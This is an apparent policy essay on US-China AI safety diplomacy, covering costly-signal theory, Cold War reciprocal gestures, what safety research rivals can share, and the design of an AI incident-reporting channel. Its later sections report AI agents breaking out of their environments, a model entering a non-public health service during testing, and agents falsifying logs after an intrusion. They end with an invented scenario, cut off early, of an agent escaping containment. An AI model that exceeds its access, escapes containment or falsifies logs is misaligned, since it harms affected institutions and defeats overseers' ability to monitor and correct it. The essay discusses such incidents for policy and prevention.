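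Unlike a player in a laboratory game, who decides alone and risks a few points, a president has to persuade other people and may not learn for years whether the rival cheated. For *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman therefore studied what governments had done, using records of reported events between the United States, the Soviet Union and China from the late 1940s to the 1980s, scored from hostile to friendly. They tested statistically whether one country's behaviour helped to predict how another would treat it soon afterwards. They found a good deal of reciprocity, but each government also had a strong tendency to go on treating the others as it had before.

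Their results suggest that a single friendly act may go unnoticed amid routine hostility, while a sustained series is more likely to get a response. But the data come mainly from newspaper reports of public events, so they leave out secret messages. They also can't show what a leader was thinking when he reciprocated.

### When a gesture is too cheap

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains why only some gestures change minds. He distinguishes between trustworthy states, which would rather cooperate than exploit a partner, and untrustworthy ones, which would rather exploit it. A state cannot see which kind its partner is, but a costly signal helps because an untrustworthy state is less willing to send one.

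Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trustworthy government values both sides cooperating at 4, exploiting a cooperative rival at 3, neither side cooperating at 1 and being exploited at -1. Let p be the probability that its rival is trustworthy and will therefore cooperate.

- Cooperating is worth 4p - 1(1 - p), or 5p - 1.
- Refusing is worth 3p + 1(1 - p), or 2p + 1.

Cooperating is at least as good as refusing when 5p - 1 is at least 2p + 1, so p must be at least 2/3. If the government puts the probability at only 0.4, it will refuse, even though it would prefer cooperation with a trustworthy rival to any other outcome.

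The rival can now make one of two gestures, again with invented figures.

| Gesture | Trustworthy rivals that make it | Untrustworthy rivals that make it | Belief if it happens | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 80% | 60% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Costly | 70% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The probability that the rival is trustworthy and makes the low-cost gesture is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the probability that it is untrustworthy and makes the gesture is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. After seeing the gesture, the government therefore puts the chance that the rival is trustworthy at 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.36), or about 0.47, and still refuses to cooperate. For the costly gesture, the corresponding probabilities are 0.28 and 0.12, so its estimate rises to 0.70 and cooperation becomes worthwhile.

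A gesture is stronger evidence the more differently trustworthy and untrustworthy rivals behave. If a government initially puts the probability that its rival is trustworthy at 0.4, seeing a gesture should raise that to 2/3 or more only if a trustworthy rival is at least three times as likely to make it as an untrustworthy one. Most diplomatic courtesies fall far short of that ratio, because an untrustworthy government can extend them just as easily.

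Four small gestures would raise belief to about 0.68 if each were independent evidence, but the real increase is smaller because a government willing to fake the first will probably fake the next three. Varying the steps, as Osgood advised, makes faking harder because the government would have to deceive in several areas at once. If a gesture would leave a country badly exposed, even a trustworthy government will not make it, so the rival learns nothing from its absence. The most useful gestures require little sacrifice from an honest government but a large one from a dishonest government.

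### Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1963

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Moscow largely stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he was ending production of strategic bombers. Within two months the two countries agreed on a hotline and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

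The sociologist Amitai Etzioni reconstructed this exchange in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) and judged that it fitted the theory of gradual reciprocal steps. Bunn says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. He also points out that the two sides continued under President Lyndon Johnson with parallel steps that Etzioni missed. In all, they reduced military budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in weapons.

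By Kydd's standard, neither side gave up much in its opening moves. Both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and the Soviet Union had little further use for new bombers once it had long-range missiles. The gestures probably worked because neither leader deeply doubted, even at the start, that the other wanted to avoid war. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them in 1962, and Cousins had already carried messages between them. Some of the later steps also had other causes. For example, Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union in October 1963 after a bad harvest left it short of grain.

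### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium, 1985 to 1987

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times and kept it for about 19 months. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that period, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) used American and Soviet documents to find out why the United States did not answer the gesture with a halt of its own. President Ronald Reagan's officials remembered that Khrushchev had declared a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Some of them believed that Moscow had hurried through an unusual number of tests just before the new halt, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had "finished their tests". The United States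 was developing new weapons and needed to test them. A halt would therefore have set back Washington more than Moscow, so American officials saw little reason to treat the proposal as evidence of peaceful intentions.

The announcement made matters worse. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 28 July and went public the next day. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, called this "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". In the interval, the White House rushed out its own offer, inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada. TASS, the Soviet news agency, dismissed the offer as a distraction, and each government took the other's gesture for propaganda.

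Gorbachev's effort still had some effect. American and Soviet experts held six meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 the two countries measured each other's explosions in a joint experiment. Goldstein and Freeman, quoted by Bidgood and Revill, concluded that the moratorium improved the Soviet image among the American public, allies and a few of Reagan's officials. Gorbachev had much more success with steps that required larger sacrifices. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, which a leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been very reluctant to do.

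### The presidential nuclear initiatives, 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He would do all this whatever Moscow did, but he listed the steps he hoped the Soviet Union would take. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a similar list. He also said he would take more than 500 long-range missiles off alert, and he declared a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush announced a second round on 28 January 1992, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, answered the next day.

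Bush prepared the other side for his offer more carefully than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in Moscow, and Bush then telephoned him before going on television. Gorbachev also telephoned Bush before replying publicly. Even so, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, recorded that senior Soviet officials doubted Bush's offer was genuine and needed persuading.

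Both governments had strong reasons to act. An attempted coup in August had left Bush worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. The US Navy was already interested in taking nuclear missiles off its surface ships, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. This self-interest made the initiatives more convincing. Bush lost little by giving up short-range weapons because he did not expect to fight a war in Europe, whereas a president who expected one would have wanted to keep them.

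The three cases differ in too many ways for us to tell which feature mattered most. Relations were good in 1991, poor in 1985 and unsettled in 1963. Bidgood and Revill think that rivals need a fair amount of trust already to read a gesture correctly. They also suggest that gestures work better when both countries have finished a round of building weapons, as in 1991. That is discouraging for AI, since both countries are developing it as fast as they can. If an American laboratory paused just after finishing its strongest model, Beijing could object, as Reagan did about the Soviet tests, that the pause came only after the work was done. Gestures that give information seem more promising than gestures of restraint, because they do not depend on who is ahead.

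Osgood's first rule, that governments should announce their steps in public, also needs amending. The experience of 1985 and 1991 favours telling the rival privately first and allowing time for questions. A government can do both if it sends the private message early enough. One day's notice was too short in 1985. Bush gave even less in 1991, but by then he and Gorbachev knew each other well.

### The precedent of weapon locks

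A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. His officials then had to decide whether to tell the Soviet Union about them. Similar locks on Soviet missiles would protect Americans from a rogue Soviet officer, but explaining the American locks too fully might help someone defeat them.

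They chose to share the idea. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in general terms in a public speech. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the United States shared "basic designs" with Moscow. But their source, *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, gives evidence only that Washington passed on general concepts. A government could likewise tell a rival that an AI agent needs an independent shut-off that the agent's own software cannot reach, without handing over the software that provides one.

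The United States later decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that American officials feared the locks would give Pakistan the confidence to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have increased the danger. RAND compares this to giving better brakes to a driver, who then drives faster. Similarly, China might put a more controllable AI system into a weapon sooner, even if the system was still unreliable.

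RAND also says that earlier contact between experts made the Soviet case possible, and that a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. In Ding's account of 1961 to 1963, such contact does not play that role. A speech can convey a general idea, so the Soviet case is weak evidence that rivals need years of expert meetings before they share anything. But engineers on both sides would have to discuss a complicated device in detail if it had to fit a rival's own weapons.

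### Which AI safety knowledge rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers of safety cooperation between rivals. Cooperation could speed up AI development everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other national secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden weakness in shared tools. They apply this list to four fields of research.

They see comparatively little risk in verification research, such as ways to prove how much computing power a developer used, or in shared protocols, such as common definitions of an AI incident, which mostly record what both sides already know. They are more cautious about methods for testing models and about shared infrastructure, since computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous models.

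Testing is sensitive because a good test has to draw out a model's best performance. The researchers give the example of the instruction "think step by step", which improved models' results on many tasks and which developers later built into some of their products. A test can also guide a developer towards a dangerous skill. RAND notes that an exam in offensive hacking could help train a model to hack. Even reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it follow its makers' values, works equally well for values that Americans reject.

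RAND would rather the two countries avoid technical subjects and discuss risk management and incident reporting. It accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American techniques in time, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter. Bucknall and colleagues would allow technical work in selected fields. RAND's caution makes sense for a first gesture, since useful non-technical ones are available, but it would be too strict as a permanent rule. It would exclude tests of whether an agent can escape containment, which matter to the United States because an agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could cause damage there.

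If Bessent goes ahead with his planned exchange of testing methods, he could start with tests of the safeguards around a model. Bucknall and colleagues think that evaluating systems for monitoring and controlling AI does not carry the same risks as evaluating the models directly. They also regard tests for false or biased content as fairly safe. The exchange should leave out tests that measure skill at cyberattacks or weapons design.

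### Four gestures compared

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume that Washington moves first.

| Gesture | Cost to the United States | What Beijing could see | How easily Washington could stop | Help to Chinese capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing incident reports | Moderate: embarrassment for companies and attacks in Congress | A great deal, since the report is public | Easily, but it cannot withdraw what it has published | Low if technical details stay out |
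| Sharing test methods | Low to high, depending on the test | The method, but not whether American developers use it | Easily, but it cannot take a method back | Low for tests of safeguards, high for tests of dangerous skills |
| Visits between safety institutes | Moderate: security checks and political risk | What the hosts choose to show | Easily | Low if visitors stay away from models and data centres |
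| A pledge on nuclear command | Low, because current policy already says much the same | The words, but not the computer systems | Easily in practice, at some cost to its reputation | None |

Incident reports look like the best place to start. A government using the talks only to slow its rival would be reluctant to publish its own laboratories' failures, so a candid report is fairly good evidence of good faith. A report from Beijing would be stronger evidence than one from Washington, because Chinese officials have more to fear from publicity and American reporters would probably uncover many American incidents anyway. China could also share how its incident-reporting rules have worked, which would help American officials without embarrassing Beijing. RAND found in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

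Visits would be harder to arrange than they look. The American partner would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department, so Bessent would need the cooperation of Lutnick, with whom he has been quarrelling in public. On the Chinese side, CnAISDA brings together several institutions, and Washington would have to ask which one would host. The nuclear security centre that the two countries opened near Beijing in 2016 shows that a physical meeting place can be valuable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that great-power competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Yet experts from both countries met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026.

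Beijing would learn very little from a new US pledge on nuclear command. The United States made one in 2022, and both presidents endorsed the principle at Lima. A hostile government could make the same pledge, since outsiders cannot inspect the computers. Washington could make the pledge more informative by specifying which tasks a human must perform. It might promise that no AI system will be able to raise the alert level of nuclear forces, which the Lima statement does not cover.

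Osgood wanted gestures that a government could reverse, while Bidgood and Revill find that a gesture is more likely to draw a reply if it is hard to reverse. Publication partly meets both conditions, because a government can stop publishing at any time but cannot take back the admissions it has already made.

### How gestures are misread

A rival may not believe a gesture even when the evidence is good. After President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the United States destroyed its stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to see a converted facility. Sergei Rogov, a Russian expert on the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances no matter what Washington did to prove them. Nixon's decision still appears to have helped the diplomacy. In August 1970 American diplomats reported signs that Moscow might negotiate a separate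 ban on biological weapons, and a year later the two governments released identical draft treaties, though the Soviet Union then secretly broke the ban.

Mixed signals are the greater danger at present. In September 2026 Trump greeted Xi on his arrival at an airfield outside Washington. Xi returned the courtesy in Shenzhen on 18 November, the first time as president that he had welcomed a foreign leader at the airport, according to CNA. Two days earlier the Commerce Department had issued its new chip rule. Chinese officials had to decide whether Trump's greeting or the rule represented American policy, and they had good reason to give more weight to the rule, since Trump gave up almost nothing by greeting Xi.

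Unannounced restraint is easy to miss. Trump did not present his reported delay of tougher chip limits as a gesture, so Beijing could see it as goodwill, a sign of the quarrel in his cabinet, or a result of Chinese pressure. The last explanation would give Chinese officials a reason to press harder.

People can also read more into a gesture than it contains. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Lima statement as an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If China later used AI to analyse warning data, an American who relied on the broader version would accuse Beijing of breaking a promise it never made. A government can prevent this by saying what its gesture does not include.

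When a rival's gesture is unclear, asking about it is usually better than dismissing it. In Bidgood and Revill's study, the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao makes this point about China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which many American officials consider empty. He suggests asking Beijing questions whose answers would show whether the promise is credible. The same approach would suit Xi's statements on human control of AI. An American official could ask which military systems the statements cover and who in the armed forces has been ordered to follow them.

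### Telling a reply from a coincidence

A government that wants a reply will be tempted to read one into unrelated actions. The best protection is for officials to write down, before making the gesture, what would count as a reply, by what date it would have to come, and what the rival would probably do anyway.

In 2022, for example, the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests with missiles launched from the ground, because such tests scatter debris. China has not destroyed a satellite this way since 2007, so its restraint after the US promise is no evidence of a reply. It also voted against a 2022 UN resolution calling on other states to make the same promise.

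Gorbachev's answer in October 1991 is at the other extreme. It came eight days after Bush's speech and matched several of his steps almost item by item, including unusual ones such as putting all strategic forces under one command. Gorbachev also praised Bush's initiative when he announced it. Coincidence could not plausibly explain all of this. The same kinds of evidence would help with AI:

- The rival does something it has rarely or never done before.
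- It acts soon after the gesture, and the step was not already in a published plan or budget.
- The step resembles the gesture in subject and size.
- The rival mentions the gesture, in public or through a private contact, as a reason for acting.

Hostile replies are often easier to recognize than friendly ones. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China introduced sweeping controls on rare earths the following month, and both governments then shelved their measures under the trade truce. CNA presents this as a precedent for how Beijing might retaliate against new chip laws. It is also evidence that the two governments can match each other's steps closely, at least when each can hurt the other.

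Suppose Washington tells Beijing in January 2027 that it will publish a report on one serious American AI incident on 1 March, and invites China to do something similar by the summer. An update to the Chinese cyberspace regulator's safety framework in April would be weak evidence of a reply, because the regulator has updated it before. A first public account of a loss-of-control incident at a Chinese laboratory would be much stronger evidence. After such an account, Washington could take a slightly larger step, such as inviting Chinese specialists to watch a test of an AI agent's containment. If China had not replied by the summer, Washington could publish a second report, since the reports are also useful at home, but it should not invite the specialists.

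## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

A government whose hospitals are failing needs to know within hours whether another country is attacking it. It cannot wait for a company's full accident report, which may take months. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November 2026 that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could carry that assurance, but only if the two governments settle some practical questions before an accident happens.

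### Which events count

In Logogram, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose defining an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual loss of accuracy, and would send attacks that clearly come from a state to other channels. But in the first hours nobody may know whether a state is responsible, so the channel should also accept events that neither side can yet explain.

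The experts who spoke to VOA differ on what should set off a warning. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country, whether or not it does damage. Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Sisson is more concerned with who is told, and would want both countries' leaders to hear quickly if an incident touched nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. The governments could combine all three ideas. Technical staff would have to write to each other about any unauthorized access, the message would be urgent if there was serious harm, and it would go to the presidents if the most critical systems were threatened.

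The 2026 incidents show why a test based on serious harm is not enough. OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are not known to have injured anyone. If the targets had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have covered both cases, but a harm test might have missed them. Beijing would still have wanted to know, because its investigators would have found a foreign intruder, which in the Hugging Face case was falsifying logs.

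Existing laws often make the same mistake, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found when they applied a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents. Their criteria worked well for single, severe events in which AI's role was clear. But California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, generally requires a confirmed injury or other harm before a company must report. A company may know that thieves have copied its model and never learn what they did with it. The researchers would therefore require immediate escalation for three kinds of event, whatever the known damage:

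- a model gives help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- someone steals a model's weights, which are its trained parameters;
- the developer loses control of a system.

The idea of a short list of incidents that must always be reported comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a government must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox. Such a list suits rivals like the US and China because it leaves less room to argue about whether an event was serious enough to report.

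The incident channel would not suit every harm. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That problem has no clear start or end, so officials using an urgent line would have to either raise it constantly or leave it out. The AI dialogue is a better place to discuss it.

For everything else, the governments need a notification threshold, and the existing models differ widely. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated memo, would require a report when an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than $200,000, or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The money thresholds differ by a factor of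 5,000. A five-hour hospital outage that killed nobody would meet the memo's threshold but fall far below SB 53's.

The European Union's rules for computer failures in finance fall in between. Firms must count the clients affected, the hours lost and the countries involved, and add up small incidents with the same cause. Adding up incidents this way would help with AI agents, since copies of one model can fail in the same way in many places.

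*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. This wording lets the sender decide what counts as a threat, and an official who wanted to avoid embarrassment could usually decide that an event was not one. It also leaves unclear whose national security counts. For example, an American AI agent in a Chinese hospital would threaten the United States only if China misread the incident.

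### Why companies have to report first

An American official cannot warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent if the company has not told him about it. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, found that technical expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a few companies while the government was catching up. Triolo therefore puts domestic reporting rules before the notification threshold. The tests by Gomez and colleagues support this order, because even a well-written criterion fails when the people applying it lack the data.

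Current reporting rules are too slow for this purpose or send the information to the wrong place. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports go to Californian or other suitable authorities, so a state office might know about a runaway agent while the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, does not. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)*. Under the code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, a provision worth copying because it gives companies less reason to delay reporting while they consult lawyers.

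China requires faster reporting for computer networks. Since November 2025, its network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. But these rules mainly concern organizations whose own networks fail, and it is less clear that they would apply to a Chinese developer whose agent caused trouble abroad.

Elmgren and Koh disagree with Triolo's order. They accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start on the channel now because it will take time to establish and the risks are growing. They are right that a channel can be useful early, since either government could ask about an intrusion it had discovered itself. But each side may misunderstand the other's silence. If a company has told nobody about its agent, Washington won't know to warn Beijing, which may conclude that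 Washington is hiding something.

Washington could open the line and reduce this danger at the same time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has testing agreements with the major American laboratories, and it could ask them to call a federal duty desk within an hour of losing control of an agent. It could then tell Beijing which companies have agreed, so that Chinese officials would at least know which kinds of accident Washington was unlikely to hear about.

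### Eight warnings a year or eighty

Suppose, using invented figures, that American companies send their government 400 incident reports a year, and that 10 of them concern events Beijing would urgently want to know about. The government would pass 8 reports to Beijing under a high threshold and 80 under a low one.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings sent in a year | 8 | 80 |
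| Average time between warnings | 6.5 weeks | 4.5 days |
| Important events among them | 6 | 9 |
| Important events missed | 4 | 1 |
| Warnings about minor events | 2 | 71 |
| Share of warnings that matter | 75% | 11% |

With the high threshold, there are four occasions a year when Chinese investigators might find an American AI agent in an important system without any explanation, and any of these could look like an attack. The low threshold reduces that to one a year, but almost nine in ten of its warnings are about minor events, and people who receive many such warnings begin to read them more slowly.

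If Chinese officials act promptly on 95% of the important warnings under the high threshold, they deal with 6 × 0.95, or 5.7 events. If the extra minor warnings under the low threshold reduce that rate to 60%, they deal with 9 × 0.6, or 5.4, so China is slightly less safe despite receiving ten times as many warnings. The low threshold does better only if officials still act promptly on more than about 63% of its important warnings.

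Technical staff could easily read 80 short messages a year. Keeping senior officials' attention would be harder, and so would handling the politics. Eighty admissions of failure a year would give opponents in Congress a lot to criticize, especially if Beijing sent only three.

Dividing the traffic would be better. The 8 most serious cases would set off an alarm at the other end at any hour, and the remaining 72 would go into a weekly bulletin that engineers read during the day. Three additional important events would reach Beijing, though up to a week late. The bulletin would also give both staffs regular practice with the line. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar distinction domestically between continuously exchanging safety knowledge and formally notifying a government of a qualifying incident.

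### What the Cold War lines were good for

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his messages to Moscow through a telegraph company's courier. Ruhl (2024) recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that Dobrynin later recalled hoping the young man would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

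The Washington-Moscow hotline was a teleprinter link, because written messages gave leaders time to think and made interpreting mistakes less likely. Each side wrote in its own language and supplied the tapes that encrypted its messages. The operators tested the line every hour, and the Americans sent texts such as passages from Shakespeare and encyclopedias. Neutral texts mattered because a test message about missiles might have alarmed someone.

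The hotline's first important use came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Kosygin wrote to Johnson that morning, and the two exchanged about 20 messages in six days. McNamara later recalled that the American end was in the Pentagon, with no direct connection to the White House. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He told Kosygin at once where they were going and that their only purpose was to investigate. Soviet forces could see the aircraft and, without the message, might have misread their purpose.

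Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast while pressing Israel for a ceasefire, which took effect that day. The hotline carried threats as well as reassurance. Ruhl warns that its effect is hard to measure, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can know how the war would have gone without it.

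In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or other unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The word "unexplained" is useful for AI because it meant that each government had to warn the other before anyone knew the cause.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for American and Soviet ships, which had been harassing each other, sometimes to the point of collision. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones concluded that the agreement had reduced dangerous encounters, partly because naval officers ran it themselves and wanted to protect their own crews. It could not stop a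 government from choosing to cause an incident, as when two Soviet ships bumped American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988. Still, a yearly meeting where American and Chinese engineers review the past year's incidents would be a sensible addition to the AI channel.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are the closest model for the channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set them up on 15 September 1987 and opened them the next year, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry. Their staff sent each other routine notices, such as warnings of missile test launches, and left crises to the hotline. Under the New START treaty of 2010, they exchanged more than 20,000 notifications. In 2013 the American and Russian governments agreed to use the same link for serious cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used it in October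 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia denied any interference, and nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the warning changed its behaviour. But American officials knew a Russian officer would read the message, because staff at the two centres had exchanged messages for decades.

### Why calls to Beijing have gone unanswered

The United States and China set up a line between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. These lines have a worse record than the US-Soviet one. According to Logogram, calls to Beijing went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again in April 2001 after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In February 2023, after an American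 fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. His ministry said Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

Some American officials and scholars think Beijing sees crisis lines as a licence for risky conduct. As they describe Beijing's reasoning, fear of an accident is one of the few things that keeps American ships and aircraft away from China's coast, and a dependable line would make American forces bolder. Defence Minister Li Shangfu gave this interpretation some support in June 2023. Asked in Singapore how to prevent dangerous encounters, he said foreign warships and aircraft should stay away from other countries' waters and airspace.

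That explanation fits American patrols fairly well but not the balloon, which was Chinese. Refusing to talk then did nothing to restrain American flights near China and left Washington to guess at Beijing's intentions. Two other explanations cover more of the cases. Chinese officials may use silence to show displeasure, as Logogram suggests for 2022 and 2023, or they may lack authority to speak until their leaders have agreed on an account of what happened.

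Beijing has sometimes taken the call. In 2020 American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. Ruhl reports that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, allegedly used the defence line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Chinese officers seem more willing to talk when they want information than when they are angry, although there are too few public cases to prove it.

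Contacts have improved recently. Global Times (2026) reports that the two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that their maritime safety talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. China's navy described the Shanghai exchanges as "candid, practical and constructive", according to Arab News (2026). Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms at a meeting with Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. This would be hard to reconcile with a settled Chinese belief that crisis lines are harmful. But officers who take part in planned meetings may still not answer the telephone after a collision.

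A Chinese official might revive the licence argument in another form, saying that the channel allows American laboratories to run dangerous experiments and apologize afterwards. Washington can answer by promising to follow each warning with a report on what the laboratory changed. To address the problem of authority, American negotiators should ask that the Chinese duty officer be free to acknowledge messages and ask technical questions without waiting for a political decision. If Beijing refuses even that, the line will probably fail as the earlier ones did.

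### Who answers and what they may say

According to Logogram, the defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too slow for responding to an AI agent that can spread in minutes. The AI channel therefore needs people on duty at all hours. The economic staffs of Bessent and He Lifeng do not investigate computer intrusions. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators.

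For the American side, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, with technical support from CAISI. The State Department already runs the American risk reduction centre, which has a civilian director and a military deputy. For the Chinese side, they propose the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, and mention that the Cyberspace Administration could lead. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes disrupt military contacts more.

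The quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, could slow the American side of the channel. The president could prevent that with a written order letting the duty desk call any laboratory directly and send a first warning without either man's approval.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also recommends frequent contact between technical experts in the two governments. An engineer who has already discussed definitions with a Chinese counterpart is less likely to misread a short message.

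The memo would have governments report within 48 hours and attach a description of the model. Both seem wrong for a first warning, which has to arrive much sooner and needs less detail. A first message could fit on half a page:

- what happened, where and when, with the times in a single agreed time zone;
- whether the system is still running and who is trying to stop it;
- whether any government agency directed it, if the sender knows;
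- what the receiver should disconnect or watch;
- what the sender does not know yet, and when the next message will come.

The receiver must also be able to tell that the message is real. A forged warning could persuade a government that an attack was an accident, and current AI systems can imitate voices well enough that it is unsafe to rely on recognizing a caller by telephone. The two governments should exchange encryption keys in person, as the hotline's users did through their embassies. Each message would carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and a serial number that would reveal a missing or repeated message. For the most serious warnings, the receiver should confirm the message over a second line.

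The sender can protect secrets mainly by leaving out details the receiver does not need, such as a model's weights, its training data and the laboratory's internal discussion. This is harder when an agent has got in through an unknown software flaw. China requires makers of network products to report such flaws to its industry ministry within two days, and American officials have to assume that Chinese intelligence services may learn of them. Washington could tell the hospital which program to switch off and reveal the flaw only once the maker has repaired it. That would protect other users, but Chinese engineers would have to trust an instruction they could not fully check.

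The receiver should acknowledge a message within about 15 minutes, say what it can see on its own networks and keep the contents confidential. It should answer questions, even if the answer is that it does not know yet. No government will promise never to retaliate, but each could promise to ask about an unexplained AI incident before treating it as an attack. People on the Chinese negotiating side said in October that they wanted to discuss what should follow if a government fails to report. In a voluntary channel, the most that could follow is probably an explanation at the next meeting. Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue with four functions, one of which is consultation and review after an incident.

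Computers can test the connection every hour, but a duty officer should also send the other side a short question every day to check that someone is there to answer. Twice a year the two staffs should work through an invented incident, at least once when it is the middle of the night in one of the capitals. They should record how long it takes to get a useful answer from someone who understands AI, since that delay is what would matter in an emergency.

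### A night at a hospital in Chengdu

Every detail of this case is invented. It takes place in winter, when Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington.

- **Hour 0** (1 a.m. in Beijing, noon the day before in Washington). An AI agent belonging to an American company leaves the environment set up for it and disrupts patient records at a hospital in Chengdu. Doctors switch to paper, and ambulances go elsewhere.
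- **Hour 1.** The hospital reports the failure to the Chinese authorities.
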